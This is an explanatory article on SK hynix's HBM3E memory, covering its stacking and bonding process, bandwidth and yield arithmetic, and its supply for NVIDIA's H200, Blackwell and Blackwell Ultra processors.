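# SK hynix HBM3E and the supply of memory for NVIDIA's H200 and Blackwell chips

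## What HBM3E is and how SK hynix makes it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor in an AI system and supplies it with data over a very wide connection. The chips are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM3E, an extended version of HBM3, is the fifth generation, after HBM, HBM2, HBM2E and HBM3. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix announced in March 2024 that it had begun volume production for one customer (SK hynix, 2024). It became the main supplier of HBM3E for the H200 and Blackwell AI processors from the American chip designer NVIDIA.

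AI processors can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. Engineers call this the "memory wall". SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for a share offering in the United States, describes it as the condition in which the speed of data delivery, not processing power, limits performance. To generate each word for a single user, a processor has to read all of a language model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, so doubling its arithmetic units would not give that user a faster answer. AEI's *SK hynix Brings New 12-Layer HBM3E to Mass Production* includes an example the company gave in September 2024, in which a processor with four HBM3E stacks could read Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, 35 times a second. That figure is correct if each parameter takes two bytes, because the model then fills 140 GB and the four stacks together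 deliver about 4,900 GB per second.

The gap between computing power and HBM bandwidth is still growing. In August 2026, Fireside Alpha quoted a speaker from the American memory maker Micron, who said computing power roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth doubles.

### The parts of a stack

An HBM3E stack has 8, 12 or 16 layers, each a DRAM chip that holds 3 GB. Vertical electrodes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through each chip, and tiny solder bumps between the chips connect the TSVs in one layer to those in the next. Gyujei Lee, who heads package development at SK hynix, says making TSVs involves drilling thousands of microscopic holes in a DRAM chip. The company has used TSVs since it developed the first HBM in 2013.

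The base die sits under the DRAM chips and passes data between them and the processor. In HBM3E it does little else. The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) calls these base dies "simple signal pass-throughs", in contrast to the more capable logic chips that SK hynix and Samsung planned for HBM4, the sixth generation.

The stack and the processor share an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries much finer wiring than a circuit board. At the 2026 Hot Chips conference, SK hynix described 1,024 data connections between the two, in 16 channels, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Fine wiring over a short distance makes so many connections practical. Patooghy (2025), in *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*, puts the resulting bandwidth at about ten times that of memory outside the processor's package.

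### Calculating the bandwidth

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections it has multiplied by the number of gigabits each connection carries per second (the per-pin rate).

Bandwidth in GB/s = data connections × per-pin rate in Gb/s ÷ 8

SK hynix's first HBM3E ran at up to 9.2 Gb/s per pin, which gives a bandwidth of 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 = 1,178 GB/s, or about 1.18 TB/s (dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes). The later 12-layer version, at 9.6 Gb/s, reaches about 1.23 TB/s. HBM3, at 6.4 Gb/s, reaches 819 GB/s, which Shilov (2024) used for comparison in *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E*.

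Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, lists the same quantities for several generations and for DDR5, the conventional DRAM of current computers.

| Memory | Data connections | Per-pin rate (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, one chip | 4 | 4.8–6.4 | 2.4–3.2 |
| HBM2E, one stack | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–461 |
| HBM3, one stack | 1,024 | 5.6–6.4 | 717–819 |
| HBM3E, one stack | 1,024 | 8.0–9.8 | 1,024–1,254 |
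| HBM4, one stack | 2,048 | 8.0–10.0 | 2,048–2,560 |

An HBM3 connection is no faster than the fastest DDR5 connection, so HBM3's bandwidth advantage comes entirely from having more connections. HBM3E keeps the same number of connections as HBM3 but runs each one about 44% faster, at 9.2 Gb/s, which makes the stack produce more heat.

### Bonding the chips

Heat from the middle of a stack has to cross several other chips, and the thin bonding layers between them, before it reaches a cooler. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) identifies the DRAM chips and those bonding layers as main bottlenecks to heat flow, and adds that some heat from the neighbouring processor enters the stack through the interposer. The way a manufacturer joins the chips therefore affects how hot the memory runs, and SK hynix chose a different method from its competitors.

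Through HBM2, SK hynix used the industry's standard method, thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). For each layer, a machine lays a film between two chips, then applies heat and pressure until the film melts and the chips bond. Samsung and Micron still worked this way in June 2024, according to TrendForce's *The HBM4 Battle Begins!* (2024). With HBM2E in 2019, SK hynix switched to mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF), which fills the gaps between chips with a liquid after the chips are in place.

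*A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, a 2023 paper by Lee, Park and four other SK hynix engineers, describes the process for an 8-layer HBM3 stack. Before stacking, SK hynix fills the TSVs with copper, thins the DRAM wafers and cuts them into chips. A machine dips each chip in flux, which helps solder stick to metal, and places it on a wafer of base dies. Once the stacks are complete, an oven melts the solder bumps in every layer together to form the joints, a step called mass reflow. A liquid epoxy compound then flows into the gaps, which are 15 micrometres high, and hardens around the stacks. The engineers chose a compound with 77% solid filler and no filler particle larger than 3 micrometres.

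A warped chip may lift away from the solder and leave an open joint, a fault the engineers found mostly at the very bottom and top of the stack. They could join chips reliably as long as the warping stayed within 20 micrometres either way. Chips from the same part of a wafer warp alike, so stacking them together makes the problem worse. Changing the mounting order to mix chips from different parts widened the tolerance to 30 micrometres. Trapped air also left voids in the epoxy under the middle of the chips. The engineers tried several patterns for pouring the epoxy and eliminated the voids by running each line of liquid across the chip centres.

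For its 12-layer HBM3 of 2023, SK hynix made each chip 40% thinner. The thinner chips warped more, and the original process could no longer keep them flat. The revised process, Advanced MR-MUF, adds a short burst of high heat as each chip is placed on the stack. SK hynix says the burst fuses the chip's bumps to pads on the chip below, which holds it flat until the main reflow. The company also introduced a new epoxy compound, which it credits with 1.6 times the heat dissipation of the old one. SK hynix makes HBM3E with Advanced MR-MUF, and The Korea Times (2026) reported in May that a newer SK hynix cooling design still builds on the process.

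### Does the liquid method run cooler?

SK hynix argues that MR-MUF allows more bumps than the film method because it needs no bonding pressure. In the film method, a machine has to push bumps through the film. More bumps need more force, and too much force cracks thin chips, which limits the number of bumps. With MR-MUF, a designer can add "dummy" bumps that carry heat but no signals, up to four times as many by the company's count. Lee, Park and colleagues compared 8-layer stacks made by each method under the same operating conditions. They found that the MR-MUF memory was 14°C cooler and attributed this to the extra bumps.

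That is a substantial difference, but it comes from the company's own engineers and from a test at 2.0 Gb/s per connection, less than a quarter of HBM3E's rate. SK hynix's promotional figures are harder to interpret because each compares two products that differ in more than their bonding. It reports 36% better heat dissipation for HBM2E than for HBM2, and 10% better for HBM3E than for 8-layer HBM3. In May 2024 TrendForce relayed further company claims that stacking pressure was down to 6%, production efficiency was up to four times higher and heat dissipation was up by 45%.

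In a 2023 Samsung simulation described in Chip Scale Review (2024), however, joints made by MR-MUF had the highest thermal resistance of the methods studied, and film joints had 35% less. Samsung had also tried MR-MUF on stacked server memory. Output rose sharply, but the product's physical characteristics deteriorated, and the company judged the process unsuitable for HBM, according to sources cited by TheElec. For its own 12-layer HBM3E, which uses an improved film process, Samsung claims 11% better thermal resistance than its predecessor. Film also avoids the need for liquid to flow through a 15-micrometre gap, because the filler is already in place when the chips meet.

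The measurement and the simulation may both be right. The thermal resistance of a layer equals its thickness divided by the product of its conductivity and area. A manufacturer can lower it by making the gap thinner or putting more metal across it. *Thermal Issues Related to Hybrid Bonding of 3D-Stacked High Bandwidth Memory* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025), a university review, describes a separate study of film bonding in which halving the gap height cut thermal resistance by 37%. Doubling the filler's conductivity cut it by only 6%, because most of the heat travels through the metal. Raising the share of metal above 30% also brought a large reduction. If those results carry over to MR-MUF, SK hynix's extra bumps matter much more than its improved epoxy, and a film joint with a thin enough gap could carry heat as well as a liquid-filled one, or better.

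ServeTheHome's notes on SK hynix's own talk at the 2026 conference list low thermal resistivity as an advantage of film, and better handling of warped thin chips as an advantage of MR-MUF. The notes agree with Samsung on heat, but they should carry little weight because the reporter typed them live and they contradict SK hynix's 2023 measurement. Settling the question would require comparing finished HBM3E stacks from both companies at the same speed and power. The evidence for MR-MUF is stronger on pressure, because that advantage follows directly from how the process works.

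### Why taller stacks are harder to make

Each added layer is another chance for the stack to fail. If each layer has a 99% chance of being sound, failures are independent and one bad layer ruins the stack, the share of good stacks is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of layers, or about 92% for 8 layers, 89% for 12 and 85% for 16. At 98% per layer, the shares fall to 85%, 78% and 72%. These percentages are illustrative, not SK hynix's own figures. A failed 16-layer stack also wastes 16 DRAM chips, compared with 8 for an 8-layer stack.

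In production, the layers do not all carry the same risk, because Lee, Park and colleagues found that open joints clustered at the ends of the stack. The success rate per layer also would not stay at 99% as stacks grow. SK hynix made its 12-layer HBM3E as thick as the 8-layer version, which required thinner chips that bend more easily. TrendForce (2025) identifies TSV yield, the share of TSVs that work, as a critical bottleneck at 12 and 16 layers. Manufacturers are considering hybrid bonding, which joins chips directly without bumps, partly to save height. SK hynix tests each finished stack before it goes onto an interposer, so that a bad stack does not ruin an expensive package.

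### The cost in wafers

Across the industry, HBM3E uses about three times as much wafer supply as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same generation of manufacturing technology, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). By June 2026, Micron was describing the ratio for HBM as more than three and rising (S&P Global, 2026).

Part of the reason is that HBM chips are larger, because TSVs take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* calculates that an SK hynix DDR4 chip, an older conventional type, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, against 0.16 for the company's HBM3. More silicon is lost to faulty chips and stacks. In 2024 TrendForce estimated that HBM chips were 35–45% larger than DDR5 chips of equal capacity and that yield, including TSV packaging, was 20–30% lower, according to TweakTown.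 If the yield difference is relative rather than in percentage points, the two effects together mean that HBM needs roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. The base die adds some silicon, but part of Micron's factor of three remains unexplained. TrendForce also estimated that HBM takes one and a half to two months longer to produce than DDR5, which slows any response to a shortage.

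Manufacturers accepted these costs because HBM sold for more than five times as much per gigabyte as conventional DRAM in 2025, according to Gartner figures in SK hynix's filing. Since HBM takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte, it brought in about 1.7 times the revenue per wafer, before the extra cost of packaging. But conventional DRAM has since become more expensive. The same filing cites a Gartner forecast that it would cost nearly three times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Unless HBM prices rise at a similar pace, conventional DRAM could become more profitable per wafer.

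## The 8-layer stack in NVIDIA's H200 and first Blackwell chips

The first HBM3E that SK hynix sold was an 8-layer stack holding 24 GB. SK hynix (2023) announced the memory in August 2023, when a customer was already evaluating samples, and planned to begin mass production in the first half of 2024. The company did not name the customer, but its press release quoted Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president, as looking forward to working with SK hynix on HBM3E. Hwang (2023) reported in *SK Hynix provides samples of best-performing HBM3E chip to Nvidia* that NVIDIA was testing the samples.

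At that stage SK hynix gave a bandwidth of 1.15 TB/s, or about 9.0 Gb/s per pin, slightly below the production version's 9.2 Gb/s. It also promised that HBM3E would work in systems designed for HBM3 without a redesign. NVIDIA made use of this compatibility in the H200, its first processor with HBM3E, which it announced in November 2023 (NVIDIA, 2023). The H200 has the same processor chip as the older H100, which used HBM3.

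SK hynix announced volume production on March 19, 2024, Korean time, and said deliveries would begin late that month. TrendForce's *SK Hynix Revealed Progress for HBM3e, Achieving Nearly 80% Yield* (2024) reports that HBM takes more than two quarters to produce, from the first wafer step to the final product. By that estimate, SK hynix would have started the wafers for its March deliveries by about September 2023, within weeks of announcing the samples and possibly before the customer had finished testing them.

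SK hynix again did not name the customer. Lee (2024), in *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix begins mass production of next generation memory chip*, a Reuters report, cited sources who said the first shipments would go to NVIDIA that month. Choi (2024), in *SK Hynix mass-produces HBM3E chip to supply Nvidia*, expected the memory to go into a processor launching in the second quarter, the same quarter in which NVIDIA planned to release the H200.

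SK hynix did not give the number of layers either, and some reports got it wrong. Clarke, in *SK Hynix begins volume production of ‘best’ HBM3E*, described a 36 GB stack of 12 chips. Shilov thought the 8-layer version more likely because it is easier to make, and Choi reported that SK hynix was still preparing its 12-layer version for sale. When SK hynix announced volume production of the 12-layer stack that September, it said that it had first delivered the 8-layer product in March and that the largest HBM3E capacity until then had been 24 GB (SK hynix, 2024).

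### Capacity and speed in NVIDIA's processors

The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to the next one, Blackwell. NVIDIA sells the B200 in groups of eight on a board called the HGX B200. It also sells the GB200, which combines a general-purpose processor with two Blackwell processors that are faster than the B200.

The H100's specifications come from *NVIDIA at SC23* (Smith, 2023), the H200's from NVIDIA's product page, and those of both Blackwell versions from a datasheet (NVIDIA, 2025). The per-pin rates below are calculated by dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by its number of connections. For the H200, 4,800 GB/s × 8 bits per byte ÷ (6 stacks × 1,024 connections) gives 6.25 Gb/s.

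| Processor | Stacks in use | Total in stacks (GB) | Usable memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Per-pin rate (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (HBM3) | 5 | 80 | 80 | 3.35 | 5.2 |
| H200 | 6 | 144 | 141 | 4.8 | 6.25 |
| B200, on the HGX board | 8 | 192 | 180 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Blackwell processor in the GB200 | 8 | 192 | 186 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100. About half of the gain comes from using a sixth memory stack, which adds 20%, and the rest comes from running each connection faster, which adds another 19%. The H100 also has six stack positions, but NVIDIA enabled only five of them.

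The H200 runs its memory at 6.25 Gb/s, about two-thirds of the rated 9.2 Gb/s and slightly below the 6.4 Gb/s that HBM3 can reach. Smith attributes this to NVIDIA fitting new memory to an existing processor, whose memory controllers (the circuits that manage traffic to and from the stacks) do not support HBM3E's full range of speeds. The H200 therefore gained mainly capacity from HBM3E, because each 8-layer stack holds 24 GB instead of 16 GB. With six stacks, it can read Llama 3 70B, which takes up 140 GB, 34 times a second, slightly fewer than in SK hynix's example with four stacks at full speed. The H200 can hold the whole model with only 1 GB to spare, while an H100 has room for little more than half of it.

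Blackwell also runs its memory below the rated speed, and because it is a new design, old controllers cannot be the cause. NVIDIA gives no reason in its datasheet. A likely one is that 9.2 Gb/s is the maximum for the memory alone, while the processor's controllers and the wiring that connects them to the memory also have to work at the chosen rate, in every unit and at operating temperature. A lower rate leaves a margin for weaker parts and would also make it easier to use stacks from more than one supplier.

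Power may matter too. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 1,000 watts for the B200 on the HGX board and 1,200 watts for the version in the GB200, which has slightly faster memory. But NVIDIA's memory bandwidth figures for the B200 are inconsistent. Its page for the DGX B200 server gives a total of 64 TB/s for eight processors, or 8 TB/s each, while its July 2025 summary of the HGX B200's carbon footprint gives up to 62 TB/s for the same number. The B200 therefore uses between 82% and 85% of the memory's rated speed, depending on the document.

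### The missing gigabytes

Usable capacity is also lower than the stacks' total, by 3 GB in the H200, 12 GB in the B200 and 6 GB in the GB200's processors. Smith says that NVIDIA holds back part of the H200's memory "for yield reasons". A fault may appear only after a stack is on the package with an expensive processor and several good stacks. Because NVIDIA advertises 141 GB rather than the full 144 GB, it can switch off a faulty area and still sell the unit as an H200.

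HWCooling's *Hopper receives faster memory and a performance increase* points out that the H200's missing 3 GB equals one DRAM layer, and suggests that NVIDIA may be able to disable a single bad layer. The 12 GB and 6 GB missing from Blackwell chips fit this explanation, since they equal four and two layers. But all these figures would fit equally well if NVIDIA reserved a small part of every stack, such as 0.5 GB in each of the H200's six, so the capacities alone don't establish which method it uses.

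The reserve matters more in the H200 than it would have in the H100, which could lose an entire stack and still meet its specification. Smith therefore expected the H200 to have a lower yield. As an illustration, suppose each stack position has a 98% chance of working. About 99% of packages would then have at least five working positions out of six, but only 89% would have all six. With eight positions, as in the B200, the share with no failures would drop to 85%.

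NVIDIA also had to buy more memory when it moved to Blackwell. An H200 contains 48 DRAM chips in its HBM3E stacks and a B200 contains 64. The GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell processors, needs 576 stacks, or 4,608 DRAM chips, not counting those that fail during production.

### The 80% yield figure

In May 2024 Kwon Jae-soon, SK hynix's head of yield, told the Financial Times that the company's HBM3E yield had almost reached its target of 80%. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"* says SK hynix had not disclosed such a figure before. Outside estimates had put the yield at 60–70%. A month earlier, the company had told investors only that it expected to reach a yield similar to HBM3's in the near future. Kwon also said that SK hynix had halved the time needed for mass production and was concentrating on the 8-layer version, which customers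 wanted most.

Kwon's 80% could be the yield of the DRAM chips before stacking or of the finished product, because Kwon spoke of the yield of "the chip". Asia Business Daily explains yield as the share of good products among finished ones, which suggests the figure is for finished stacks. In that case, if layers fail independently, each layer succeeded about 97.2% of the time. A stack yield of 65% would require about 94.8% per layer, so a modest improvement per layer would account for the whole difference between the outside estimates and Kwon's figure. If Kwon meant individual DRAM chips, stacking would cause further losses. For example, an 80% chip yield followed by an 80% stacking yield would leave 64% of the original chips in working products.

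Asia Business Daily and TrendForce also report an industry estimate of 40–60% for TSV yield. This probably refers to the share of chips or stacks that get through the TSV process intact, since a chip in which half the TSVs failed would be useless. But if SK hynix were losing 40% or more of its product at that step and including those losses in its overall yield, that yield could not be close to 80%. The two figures must describe different stages, dates or manufacturers, or one of them is wrong.

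Nobody outside SK hynix could check Kwon's figure against production records. Memory makers treat yield as a trade secret, and the company did not publish how many stacks it had started or how many had passed. Even NVIDIA would normally see only the stacks that SK hynix had tested and chosen to ship. Kwon could know the true yield but also had a reason to report a high one, since SK hynix was competing for orders. The lower industry estimates also lacked published data, so they don't reliably correct Kwon's figure.

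Other company statements from 2024 are only weak evidence of how many stacks SK hynix discarded. In May, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said that the company had almost sold out its HBM capacity for 2024 and 2025, which is evidence of demand. In September, Park Moon-pil, the vice president in charge of HBM product engineering, said that the memory had passed customer tests without problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Park Moon-pil, SK Hynix Vice President, "HBM3E 8-Stack Tests All Passed"*. Passing these tests means that the stacks a customer receives are good enough, but a manufacturer could achieve that while discarding many others.

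### Whose memory is in the H200 and B200

NVIDIA's specifications do not identify the memory supplier, and it cannot be inferred from them because SK hynix and Micron both made 24 GB, 8-layer stacks. Micron (2024) said in February 2024 that its HBM3E would be part of the H200. The evidence for SK hynix comes from press reports and timing. Reuters' sources said SK hynix's first stacks were going to NVIDIA in March 2024, and by May Asia Business Daily was listing NVIDIA as a current customer. NVIDIA had unveiled the B200 only the day before SK hynix announced volume production, so the earliest deliveries were probably for Hopper processors. These could have included both the H200 and the HBM3E version of the GH200, which pairs a Hopper processor with a general-purpose one.

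TweakTown's *SK hynix shows off HBM3E 12-Hi chips* reported that SK hynix later displayed its HBM3E beside an H200 and a GB200 at a trade event in October 2024. The display is weak evidence of supply, particularly because the stack shown was the 36 GB version, which does not match the capacity of either product. Together, the reports make it very likely that SK hynix supplied the H200, but they do not show how NVIDIA divided its orders between SK hynix and Micron.

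TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes electronics apart to study them, examined a processor from an HGX B200 and confirmed in April that its memory came from SK hynix. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, a TechInsights report, traces the processor to a Supermicro server and identifies all eight stacks as SK hynix HBM3E. This proves that SK hynix supplied memory for at least some B200s, but one processor is not enough to show that it was the only supplier.

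Micron may also have supplied 8-layer stacks for the first Blackwell chips. AIwire's *Micron Expands AI Memory Portfolio with HBM3E and SOCAMM* (2025) reproduces a March 2025 announcement in which Micron described its 8-layer stack as "available for" the HGX B200 and GB200 NVL72, but said its 12-layer stack "is integrated into" systems using Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell. "Available for" is the weaker claim, since a supplier can make a part available without selling many. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* reports that the first Micron HBM the company analysed came from a Blackwell Ultra system.

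Samsung is a less likely source for the first B200s. In September 2025 an analyst at SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Samsung's HBM3E had still not passed the tests for NVIDIA's most advanced processors. The article, *How AI has powered up memory chips* (Davies, 2025), calls SK hynix NVIDIA's "principal supplier" of HBM. That agrees with the teardown, but the description covers more than these two products.

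### Demand from China

United States export controls introduced in December 2024 stopped memory makers from selling advanced HBM to China as separate stacks. Davies explains that the same memory could still enter China inside an AI processor if the processor stayed below certain performance limits. NVIDIA's H20 qualified; it calculates more slowly than the H100 but has better memory performance. Chinese demand for HBM could therefore reach Korean and American memory makers as orders from NVIDIA.

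Exports of the H200, which needs six 24 GB stacks per processor, would add to HBM3E demand in the same way. An order for 100,000 would take 600,000 stacks, the same number as 75,000 B200s. Customers have to order HBM about a year before it is made, according to a Citigroup analyst quoted by Davies, so if the Chinese market opened suddenly, exports would at first have to draw on existing stocks or on memory intended for other buyers.

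## The 12-layer stack in Blackwell Ultra and the 16-layer stack

On September 25, 2024, six months after its first 8-layer deliveries, SK hynix announced mass production of a 12-layer HBM3E stack. The new stack has four more of the same 3 GB DRAM chips, which raises its capacity from 24 GB to 36 GB. The company rated it at 9.6 Gb/s per pin, up from 9.2 Gb/s, which raises peak bandwidth by only 4%, so buyers were mainly paying for the added capacity.

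SK hynix moved quickly from 8-layer to 12-layer HBM3E. In October 2024 it told investors that 12-layer shipments would start that quarter and that the 12-layer product would outsell the 8-layer one in the first half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *HBM3E 12-Stack Expected to Surpass 8-Stack Sales*. By April 2025 the company expected 12-layer stacks to bring in more than half of its HBM3E revenue starting in the second quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Posts Record-Breaking Q1 Operating Profit of 7.4 Trillion Won*. If prices rose in line with capacity, 12-layer stacks would bring in half of the revenue when they made up 40% of stacks sold.

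### Twelve chips in the height of eight

The 12-layer stack is no taller than the 8-layer one because SK hynix made each DRAM chip 40% thinner. Twelve of the thinner chips take up as much height as 7.2 of the old ones, 10% less than the eight in the earlier stack. The four extra bonding gaps have to fit into the height saved.

TweakTown's *SK hynix, Samsung, and Micron fighting for NVIDIA supply contracts*, which relays a report by the South Korean outlet ETNews, gives the thickness of each chip in a 12-layer stack as about 50 micrometres, the bonding material as about 10 and the whole HBM3E package as 725. Twelve such chips and twelve layers of bonding material would add up to 720 micrometres, leaving only 5 for the base die, so the real chips or bonding layers must be somewhat thinner.

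SK hynix credits Advanced MR-MUF with 10% better heat dissipation than "the previous generation", but doesn't give test conditions or name the earlier product. Elsewhere the company says HBM3E improved heat dissipation by 10% over 8-layer HBM3, so this is probably the same comparison. A gain over the 8-layer HBM3E would be surprising, since heat from the lowest chip has four more bonding layers to cross.

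SK hynix has not published a yield for the 12-layer stack. Kwon Jae-soon's figure of almost 80%, which Asia Business Daily reported in May 2024, predates 12-layer mass production by four months. If Kwon meant finished 8-layer stacks, and if each added layer were no riskier than the first eight, the yield would fall to about 72% at 12 layers and 64% at 16. To stay at 80% with 12 layers, SK hynix would have had to raise the success rate per layer from 97.2% to 98.2% while stacking thinner chips. It may have done so. In January 2026 the company told investors it wanted HBM4 to match the yield of HBM3E, according to Asia Business Daily, but did not give a number for that yield. By then it had expected 12-layer stacks to dominate its HBM3E sales for most of a year, so management was presumably content with their yield.

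### Blackwell Ultra's memory

NVIDIA used the 12-layer stack in Blackwell Ultra, which it sells in the eight-processor HGX B300 and the 72-processor GB300 NVL72 rack. NVIDIA lists eight 12-layer stacks per processor with a total of 288 GB, or 36 GB per stack. In a correction note dated September 2025, the company wrote that the processor has 12 stacks instead of 8, which contradicts the main text. The note probably confuses stacks with layers, because NVIDIA gives a memory width of 8,192 bits, which means eight stacks at 1,024 connections each. The total capacity fits either count, since twelve 8-layer stacks would also make 288 GB.

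| Processor | Stacks | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Per-pin rate (Gb/s) | Time to read all memory once (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, as in the GB200 | 8 × 8-layer | 192 | 8 | 7.8 | 24 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8 × 12-layer | 288 | 8 | 7.8 | 36 |

Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than Blackwell but no more bandwidth. Its connections run at 81% of the stack's rated speed of 9.6 Gb/s. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X* calculated in 2024 that eight stacks would deliver 9.83 TB/s at the full rated speed. The article also predicted that processor designers would stay below that speed for reliability.

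NVIDIA raised peak speed in its 4-bit number format from 10 petaFLOPS in Blackwell to 15 in Blackwell Ultra (a petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second), so Blackwell Ultra can do 1,875 calculations for each byte that arrives from memory, compared with Blackwell's 1,250. This worsens the memory wall for any task that has to fetch most of its data afresh. But the additional memory capacity lets a processor hold a larger model without using slower memory elsewhere, or keep more and longer conversations in progress at once.

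NVIDIA says that models with more than 300 billion parameters fit entirely in the 288 GB, but that depends on the number format. 300 billion parameters need 600 GB at two bytes each and 300 GB at one byte each, so neither format fits. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which takes about 4.5 bits per parameter including shared scaling factors, they need about 169 GB, leaving about 119 GB free.

Each Blackwell Ultra processor uses 96 DRAM chips in its stacks, compared with 64 in a B200. A GB300 NVL72 rack needs 6,912, not counting any that fail in production. NVIDIA's move to 12 layers therefore increased its demand for HBM wafers by at least half per processor.

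Micron also supplied 12-layer stacks for Blackwell Ultra. The one that TechInsights took apart came from an HGX B300. TrendForce's *SK hynix Delivers World's First 12-Layer HBM4 Samples* (2025) mentions reports that SK hynix had won exclusive 12-layer supply for the GB300. Those reports could still be true, because the GB300 and the HGX B300 are different products.

### Reading a model 35 times a second

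SK hynix based its example of a processor reading Llama 3 70B 35 times a second on four 12-layer stacks at their full rated speed. With two bytes per parameter, the calculation is:

4 stacks × 1,229 GB/s ÷ 140 GB = 35.1 reads per second

The higher speed of the 12-layer stack contributes little to this result, since four stacks at the older 9.2 Gb/s would allow 33.6 reads. Capacity matters more, because the model would not fit in the 96 GB of four 8-layer stacks but just fits in the 144 GB of four 12-layer stacks.

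Each read produces one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, so 35 reads per second gives at most 35 tokens per second. That calculation uses the memory's rated speed. At Blackwell Ultra's 7.8 Gb/s, the same four stacks would provide about 29 reads per second. No processor sustains its peak rate, because DRAM has to pause to refresh its cells and to switch between rows of data.

The example also leaves out the KV cache, a language model's working record of the text so far, which the model has to read too for each new word. If the cache filled the 4 GB that the model leaves free, the ceiling would drop from 35 to 34 words per second. The speed loss is small, but a longer conversation, or a second user with one just as long, would not fit in memory.

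Other omissions make the figure too low as a measure of a whole system's output. A single read of the parameters can produce the next word for many users at once, provided the memory has room for all their caches. Storing the parameters at 4.5 bits each shrinks the model to about 39 GB, which the same four stacks could read about 125 times a second. A Blackwell Ultra processor, with eight stacks at NVIDIA's actual speed, could read the two-byte version 57 times a second.

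### The 48 GB stack

SK hynix announced a 16-layer HBM3E at an event in Seoul on November 4, 2024. Chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said it would hold 48 GB and use Advanced MR-MUF, and the company planned to bring it to market in 2025 (SK hynix, 2024). It promised customers samples early that year.

Lee, Cho and colleagues had already presented a 16-layer HBM3E stack at the 2024 International Solid-State Circuits Conference, in *A 48GB 16-High 1280GB/s HBM3E DRAM with All-Around Power TSV*. TechRadar's *Samsung's arch-rival presents HBM3E memory chip that could power Nvidia's Blackwell B100* identifies the stack as SK hynix's. The paper's full title indicates two changes involving the TSVs. The engineers rearranged the TSVs that carry power, which matters more in a tall stack because current for the top chip has to pass through every chip below it. They also changed the timing signals that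 accompany data being read, to reduce the area that TSVs take up.

| HBM3E version | Capacity (GB) | Top per-pin rate (Gb/s) | Peak bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity of eight stacks (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | 24 | 9.2 | 1.18 | 192 |
| 12-layer | 36 | 9.6 | 1.23 | 288 |
| 16-layer, conference design | 48 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 384 |

Kwak said the 16-layer stack could improve performance over the 12-layer version by up to 18% in training and up to 32% in inference (running a finished model). These figures are the best results, not typical ones. SK hynix did not name the model, the processor or the number of stacks, or say whether it had measured or simulated the gains.

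Bandwidth cannot account for the gains. A 16-layer stack has the same 1,024 connections as an 8-layer one, although Fortune (2024) wrote that additional layers add bandwidth, and even the conference design is only 4% faster than the 12-layer product. Capacity is a more likely explanation. On a processor with eight 16-layer stacks, a 140 GB model would leave 244 GB free for users' conversations, 65% more than the 148 GB left with 12-layer stacks, so each pass through the model could serve more people. The Next Platform's *We Can't Get Enough HBM, Or Stack It Up High Enough* similarly argued that month that if doubling the memory on the same processor nearly doubles its performance, then memory is the bottleneck. A 32% gain is plausible for a busy system that has run out of memory, but a single user whose model already fits in 288 GB would notice almost no difference.

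SK hynix expected little demand for 16-layer HBM3E and developed it largely as practice. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Introduces World's First 16-High HBM3E, Providing Samples in Early 2025* (2024), Kwak said that demand for 16-layer memory would open up with HBM4, and that the company was developing the HBM3E version to "secure technological stability".

TrendForce's *SK hynix Leads the Market with HBM3e 16hi Products, Boosting Capacity Limits* (2024) also described a possible commercial use for the 16-layer stack. Eight stacks would give a processor 384 GB, more than the 288 GB planned for Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell. The article suggested that they might suit both cloud companies' own AI chips and general-purpose processors, for customers who wanted capacity without HBM4's larger chips and doubled connections. Tom's Hardware warned at the time of the announcement that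 the product could be short-lived, because Rubin would use HBM4.

### Hybrid bonding as the backup

Kwak also said that SK hynix was developing hybrid bonding as a backup process for the 16-layer stack. In hybrid bonding, a machine places chips directly against each other at room temperature. Heating them above 200°C then fuses the glass-like insulation on their surfaces and joins the copper contacts, with no solder bumps and no gap to fill. ETNews' figure of 10 micrometres per gap implies that sixteen gaps take up 160 micrometres, more than a fifth of the height of an HBM3E package. Without the gaps, SK hynix could use thicker, stiffer chips in the same height, and heat would escape more easily.

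The company needed a backup because adding four layers left so little room. ETNews reports that the chips in a 16-layer stack are about 30 micrometres thick. At the 2026 Hot Chips conference, SK hynix said it had cut chip thickness, gap height and bump spacing roughly in half, according to ServeTheHome. The notes compare this with the 12-layer stack, but going from 12 layers to 16 in a fixed height requires each layer to shrink by only a quarter, while halving fits a comparison with 8 layers.

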